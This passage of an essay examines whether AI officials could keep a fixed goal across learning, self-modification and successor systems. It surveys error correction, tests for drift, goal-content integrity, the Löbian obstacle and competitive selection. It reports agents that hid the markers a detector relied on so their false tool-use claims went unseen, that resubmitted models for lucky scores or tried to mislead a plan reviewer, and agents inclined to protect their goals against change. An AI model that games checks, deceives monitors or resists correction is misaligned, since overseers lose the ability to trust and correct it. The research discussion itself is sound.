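Governments have not agreed to anything close to this. After a US-China summit in September 2026, experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to warn each other about dangerous incidents, but not to discuss broader governance. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Inspectors may get further within their own countries, under arrangements that would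 not admit a rival government's inspectors. Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can already examine training data and algorithms, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

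## Keeping a goal fixed through learning and self-modification

Premise 4 was that copies can keep their goal over time. A magistrate could pass every inspection in its first year and still have a different goal thirty years later. Damage to its stored files could change the goal, and so could what it learns in office. The court might also replace it with a successor system (a new or modified AI system that takes over its work) and get the goal slightly wrong. Engineers can prevent file damage almost completely. Learning and replacement are harder to make safe, but a service that avoided both would never get better at its job.

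### What error correction protects

An operator can correct almost any random damage to a file by storing several copies and taking the majority value at each position. In the earlier example, the majority of three copies was wrong at a given position about three times in a million. With five copies it would be wrong about once in 100 million, and with seven about 35 times in a trillion.

Error-correcting codes give similar protection with much less storage. Forethought cites the noisy-channel theorem. The theorem implies that, under certain assumptions about the errors, adding a fixed proportion of extra data can make the chance of an error in a long message arbitrarily small.

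Calculations need protection too, because a mistake in one step feeds into the next. The simplest method is to split the calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. In the example above, two extra machines cut the error rate by a factor of about 300, so a calculation 300 times as long needs only about two more machines for each part. In general, the total work for a calculation of *w* steps grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, which is feasible even when *w* is huge.

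These methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer damages every bit at once. The operator therefore also has to keep copies in distant places and replace any that are lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy the stored description of the goal.

But error correction guarantees only that a machine stores its data and runs its program correctly, and a correctly run program can still change what an agent wants. Suppose an AI magistrate reads twenty years of petitions and gradually starts to care more about public order than about famine relief. If the court runs that magistrate on three machines with identical inputs, all three will reach the same new priorities, so a vote among them will not detect the change.

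Whether learning changes an agent's goal depends on whether the agent can keep that goal separate from everything else it knows. Hanson doubted that it could. Forethought thinks it may be possible to design such an agent, but notes that people's values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought.

Some causes of drift in human values need not affect software. People's values shift with hunger, age and the views of those around them, probably because such shifts helped their ancestors to reproduce. Developers who understood how training forms goals could remove or weaken these tendencies. An AI official would still have to learn new facts and consider new arguments to be of any use.

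### Copying from the master or from the last copy

Even when each copy of a model file is made from the previous one, the thousandth can be identical to the first. If each system instead passes on its goal by training its successor, small losses can build up, as they did when people repeatedly redrew an owl until it became a cat.

If each generation preserves a fraction *f* of the goal, the share left after *n* generations is *f*ⁿ. At 99.9 percent per generation, a chain of 1,000 keeps

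$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

or about 37 percent of the original. If all 1,000 systems learned directly from the master instead, each would keep 99.9 percent.

| Preserved per generation | Left after 100 generations | Left after 1,000 | Left after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | less than 0.01% | almost nothing |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A thousand generations of human officials who each serve for thirty years would take 30,000 years, while a thousand generations of AI systems that a developer replaces every month would take 83 years. A state that replaced its systems monthly for a million years would go through 12 million generations. To keep half its goal to the end, it could lose no more than about one part in 17 million at each replacement.

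This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because errors might cancel out or all add up in the same direction. A percentage of a goal is also imprecise, since changing 0.1 percent of a constitution could mean moving a comma or deleting the word "not".

Going back to the master stops the losses from compounding, but the master contains no information about events after the court saved it. The court could teach each fresh copy everything it had missed. After two hundred years, though, a new magistrate would have to learn all that history before its first ruling, and the learning could change its goal too.

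### What the remedies cost

Forethought generally advises institutions that fear drift to give less power to systems that have learned a great deal on the job and more to systems that have changed little. Regular resets, as in Shulman's staffing procedure, are the most direct way to do this. They also make testing easier, because examiners only have to cover what an official could encounter in one term.

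Shorter terms reduce drift but lose experience. Suppose a new magistrate works at half its normal output for its first six months, and its annual risk of drift grows in proportion to its time in office. With one-year terms, the court loses a quarter of each magistrate's output to learning. With five-year terms, it loses only 5 percent, but the average annual risk of drift is five times as high.

The court could soften this trade-off by finding the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it a useful skill, testing the result thoroughly, and resetting officials to that version from then on. This is worthwhile for a skill that 1,500 magistrates need, such as reading a ledger. It would be a lot of work for knowledge that matters in only one county and goes out of date in a year.

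Some jobs take too long for frequent resets. An engineer working on a ten-year flood-control scheme, for example, has to remember the work of earlier years. Forethought suggests that copies with much less exposure to the subject could supervise such an engineer and approve each new insight or design. They would only have to judge whether a decision might be catastrophic, not whether it was the best one. But the research could go only as fast as the supervisors can follow. If an idea takes ten years to understand, they must reject it, approve it without understanding it, or study it for so long that they lose the inexperience that made them trustworthy.

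For an important decision, such as whether to go to war, the court could start several fresh copies of the original system as judges and give each a different summary of the situation, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The judges could then compare their conclusions and advise on how to brief further copies. A majority vote would remove random differences, but not faults they all share. The briefing takes the most work, and it grows longer as the world changes. It also gives influence to whoever writes it, and those who know enough to do so are the experienced officials, human or AI, whom the judges are supposed to check.

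An institution could also refuse to consider ideas that cause trouble. If an argument kept leading supervisors to conclude that officials had been corrupted, or left the fresh judges unable to agree, the institution could choose a safe but inferior option and stop considering the argument. It could even build weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from everyone else. Forethought points out that a set of values could survive this way even if philosophical reflection would show it to be incoherent.

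Ending inquiry is the most reliable way to keep a goal fixed, but also the most damaging. An institution that stops asking questions cannot discover that its founders made a mistake. If it also stops developing technology, it may never leave Earth, which will eventually become uninhabitable. Long before then, it would be vulnerable to any rival that kept developing technology. Japan's rulers, for example, suppressed firearms only until the American fleet arrived.

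Founders could adopt the remedies in stages. They could start by making the state stable for a few decades, and use that time to learn how to make it stable for centuries and to decide what they wanted to preserve. But if the goal drifted during those decades, later improvements would preserve the drifted version.

### Telling drift from sound reinterpretation

An official can change its rulings without changing its goal. Suppose a charter orders officials to defend the capital. They build walls at first, then switch to radar stations after aircraft are invented, which serves the same goal in new circumstances. Later they forbid residents to speak to foreigners, and say that this is also defence. That may be true, or the officials may have come to value control for its own sake.

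Forethought gives three signs that a system has drifted. The clearest is that what the system now wants contradicts a plain statement of its original values, in a way any sensible listener would notice. For example, if the charter says that residents may speak to whomever they like, a ban on speaking to certain people is drift.

If the charter doesn't cover a case, the court could give a less-informed copy of the same system a short, accurate summary of what the official wants or how it reasons. If the copy is confident that the official has broken a rule the copy never wanted anyone to break, the official has probably drifted. Forethought suggests having limited AI systems search for summaries that would lead the copy to that conclusion.

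The remaining sign is that a judgment depends on something that should not matter by the judges' own standards, such as the order in which they heard the arguments. This is fairly easy to measure. If 80 of 100 fresh judges vote for war after hearing the general first, but only 30 of 100 after hearing the treasurer first, the votes show more about the effect of speaking order than about whether to go to war.

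None of these tests is very secure. A summary can be accurate but misleading. For example, "officials are releasing captured rebels" may describe an amnesty that ended a civil war. A test based on the reactions of less-informed copies tends to favour the past. If the founders assumed that some people could own others, a copy of their original system might well regard abolition as a betrayal. Forethought acknowledges that its remedies would suppress changes that come from reflection as well as those nobody wants. The test of order would miss a flaw that led every judge to the same wrong conclusion regardless of what it heard first.

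The judges might also agree because they had all discovered the same truth. Forethought allows that institutions that think hard enough about philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, for example if there are objective moral truths they can all find. In that case, an institution could preserve any values it liked only by refusing to do some of that thinking.

### Goals whose concepts stop making sense

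Reinterpretation is hardest when a goal depends on a concept that no longer applies. Peter de Blanc named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is its account of what exists, and its goal usually refers to things in that account. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined.

We can write the old goal as a function *u* that scores states described in the old concepts. The agent now describes the world in new concepts, and *u* does not apply to them. It needs a translation *f* that turns each new description *s*′ into an old one, so that it can use

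$$u'(s') = u(f(s'))$$

Different translations produce different goals, and a perfectly preserved copy of *u* does not determine which one to use.

For example, suppose the court's goal is to share electricity equally among all its subjects. One province has a million ordinary people. Another has 1,000 people who have become emulations, each running as 2,000 copies. If each original person counts as one subject, the first province should get 99.9 percent of the electricity. If each running copy counts as one, it should get a third. The founders never had to choose between these definitions, because nobody could copy himself when they wrote the goal.

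De Blanc argued that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving such crises. A central interpreter could at least keep two provinces from fighting over the meaning of "subject", because both would follow the same ruling. But the ruling might still be arbitrary, and officials could follow it faithfully for a million years without anyone being able to say whether they had kept the founders' goal.

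Forethought regards shifts in concepts as an especially difficult kind of drift. It still thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, and it knows of no specific, credible objection to complete stability. It says its arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent that a society lasting a trillion years is feasible, which is more cautious than its best guess. These judgments rely partly on the institution having the option to avoid hard questions, so one that wanted to keep learning would have less reason for confidence.

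### Why an agent might protect its own goal

The remedies so far rely on the institution to prevent drift, but the officials might also try to prevent it themselves. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. He called this goal-content integrity.

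Suppose an AI official will control 100 units of silver next year and wants to spend it all on canals. Somebody offers to change its goal so that it will want walls instead. By its present standards, a unit spent on walls is worth only 0.3 of a unit spent on canals, so it would lose 70 units of value by accepting. The official would be happy with the walls afterwards, but that doesn't affect its choice, because it judges the offer by its present goal.

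Stephen Omohundro developed the underlying idea in 2008, when he argued that advanced AI systems would tend to have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. Bostrom preferred to speak of instrumental reasons because "drive" suggests an inner urge, and people can have a reason to do something without an urge to do it, as when they file tax returns to stay out of trouble.

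The argument applies only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An official that wants prosperity should give up canals if railways turn out to work better. Bostrom thought that preserving the final goal could matter more to a software agent than preserving any particular running program, because an agent that can make exact copies of itself does not depend on any one copy surviving.

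He also listed four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goal:

- Partners can inspect its goals, and it gains by proving that it will keep its promises. An official might give up 5 units' worth of its present aims to make a treaty worth 20.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a goal about its own goals, such as to become compassionate.
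- Part of its goal takes more resources to store or process than that part is likely to be worth.

The exception for promises is particularly awkward for a court that uses copies as diplomats, because an official's skill at pursuing its goal could lead it to change that goal.

An agent may also have the motive Bostrom describes for preserving its goal but lack the ability to do so. He suggested that people often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are. A language model that learned its goal through training may not know its goal precisely either. If the goal changes gradually, the model may not notice, and it will then have the same reason to protect the new goal as it had to protect the old one. An agent that protects its goal will therefore protect whichever goal it has when it starts doing so, even one that a developer gave it by mistake.

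### Proving that a successor can be trusted

An agent that wants to preserve its goal should build only successors that share that goal, so it needs a way to tell which ones will. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, studies this problem for idealised agents that act only when they can prove that an action serves their goal. It calls agents "tiling" if they would approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern could repeat from one generation to the next.

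Suppose a parent agent and its successor both do their proofs in the mathematical system *T*. The parent cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because it does not know what situations the successor will meet. It needs a general guarantee that anything the successor proves is true. In symbols, □φ implies φ for every statement φ, where □φ means "*T* proves φ".

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out for any consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic:

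$$\text{If } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". If *T* could prove the guarantee for the false statement 0 = 1, it could also prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. The parent therefore cannot give a blanket guarantee for a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if the successor is a bit-for-bit copy.

The parent could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor. A lineage that started with 100 steps of strength to give up would use them up in 100 generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

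*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, made progress with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. The algorithm learns to trust its later probabilities. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90 percent, it gives the statement about that much now. This result holds only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The result also concerns beliefs rather than goals. An agent could trust its successor's mathematics completely without knowing what the successor wanted.

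The obstacle would not stop a court from using copies, because no practical AI official acts only on proof, and the court can judge a system by testing it from outside. But tests leave some risk in every generation, and a state that hopes to last for millions of years can accept very little risk.

### Agents that modify themselves

Researchers who build self-modifying systems have mostly replaced proof with testing. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own program, and tested each new version on programming tasks. The agent's score on a set of real software repairs rose from 20 to 50 percent, although the underlying language model's weights did not change.

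In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the agent for no longer falsely claiming to have used its tools. One version of the agent removed the markers the detector relied on, which raised its score even though it still made the false claims. A court that chose the highest-scoring successor would have chosen this version.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao and colleagues looked more broadly for unintended changes in agents that improved themselves by retraining their models, accumulating memories, making tools or reorganising how they worked. They found problems with all four methods, even with leading models of the time. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and others made or reused tools with security flaws. These results and the experiments on agents that drift from their instructions both concern unsafe behaviour over fairly short periods, so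 they provide little evidence about what an agent's goal would be after decades.

### AI systems that help to build their successors

AI companies already use their models to develop new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

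The estimate depends on Claude's own judgment. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Both could overrate Claude's work in the same way, but that would not easily explain a rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months unless the way they rated tasks had also changed.

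About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. Raj reports that a monitor checked all their actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of these reached a human. So people still supervise the work but see very little of it directly.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Globaia notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.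 If faster progress means more generations of models per year, a lineage that loses a little of its goal in each generation will also drift faster.

Automated researchers could help prevent this if they are good at correcting their successors. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, including deception, power seeking and excessive agreement with users. For each kind, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on the model, training it for about 30 minutes per attempt. Each agent began every attempt in a fresh session and relied on notes about what it had already tried, like an official whose memory the court erases but who may keep a manual.

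The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

They combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, as measured by three other tests.

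For all ten failures, Claude's leading method beat the untrained model on tests that the agents had never seen. The methods also helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the failures but did not eliminate them, and Anthropic reports that the share of the gap closed ranged from 26 to 96 percent.

Claude's best methods also beat the best proposals from 28 human safety researchers on the seven failures the researchers addressed. The contest was unequal, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150.

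The experiment closest to succession used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Its best set contained only about 2,400 examples. Sonnet had optimised its data against the same kind of automated audit that produced these scores, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did. The early version had also received some training with alignment in mind before Sonnet started.

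This is good evidence that an AI system can reduce known faults in a successor about as capable as itself, but weaker evidence that a lineage can preserve a goal. In the main experiments, Claude was not allowed to train the other models on its own answers, so these experiments did not test whether a system can pass on its own values. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is what a new official would go through next. The agents could improve only what people already knew how to measure, so a successor with a rare or unfamiliar fault might look as good as one without it.

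Monitors also found the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a lucky score, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more determined to score well could manipulate the tests. If such an agent were training its own replacement, each generation could teach the next how to pass the tests.

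### Whether competition selects for changed goals

A developer may feel forced to adopt a modification even when they know it might alter a system's goal. Shulman described this danger for emulations that compete for computing power. If some alterations make emulated workers more productive but increase the risk of insanity or changed values, groups that refuse them may become unable to afford the computing power they need to run. Over time, this could produce a population that earlier generations would consider worthless.

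Even a small growth advantage can let emulations that accept a risky alteration spread widely. Suppose they start as 1 percent of all emulations, and their numbers grow by 2 percent relative to the rest every three weeks. After 232 such periods, or a little over 13 years, they make up half the population. Shulman thought that an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks, so this pace is not especially fast for his scenario.

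Forethought gives a reason to expect weaker selection. If developers can give capable AI systems any goal they like, systems with very different goals may be equally good at building factories and winning wars, since these are useful for almost any purpose. Goals would then make little difference to which systems prosper. But this does not fully answer Shulman, because in his example competition favours an alteration that raises productivity and changes the system's values as a side effect.

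His own answer was a singleton, a single power able to control such competition everywhere, like the dominant power that Forethought describes. Error correction would help a singleton by nearly eliminating the random copying errors that evolution depends on in living things, although copies would still vary with their experiences.

A power that suppresses competition must also watch for it. Forethought considers the extreme case, in which one human-level AI system watches each person and each unreliable AI system. In 2022, hardware with perhaps as much processing power as a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or nearly $88,000 a year, and Forethought expects the price to fall a great deal. A more capable AI system is harder to watch, because the watcher may not understand its actions. A power that kept its own systems simple to keep their goals fixed might therefore have to ban more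 capable ones everywhere.

It would also have to become dominant before competition changed its goals. Shulman recognised that this pressure could produce emulations with quite inhuman values before anyone established a singleton, so he suggested shaping early emulations carefully. A power that won by accepting every productive alteration might then keep its goal fixed, but that goal could already be far from the one its founders chose.

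Selection would continue inside the state even without rivals. If the court tested a hundred candidate successors every year and appointed the one with the highest score, it would favour whatever raised scores, including a talent for fooling the examiners. Choosing at random among the candidates that met a fixed standard would weaken this pressure, but the court would also give up some of the improvement it wanted.
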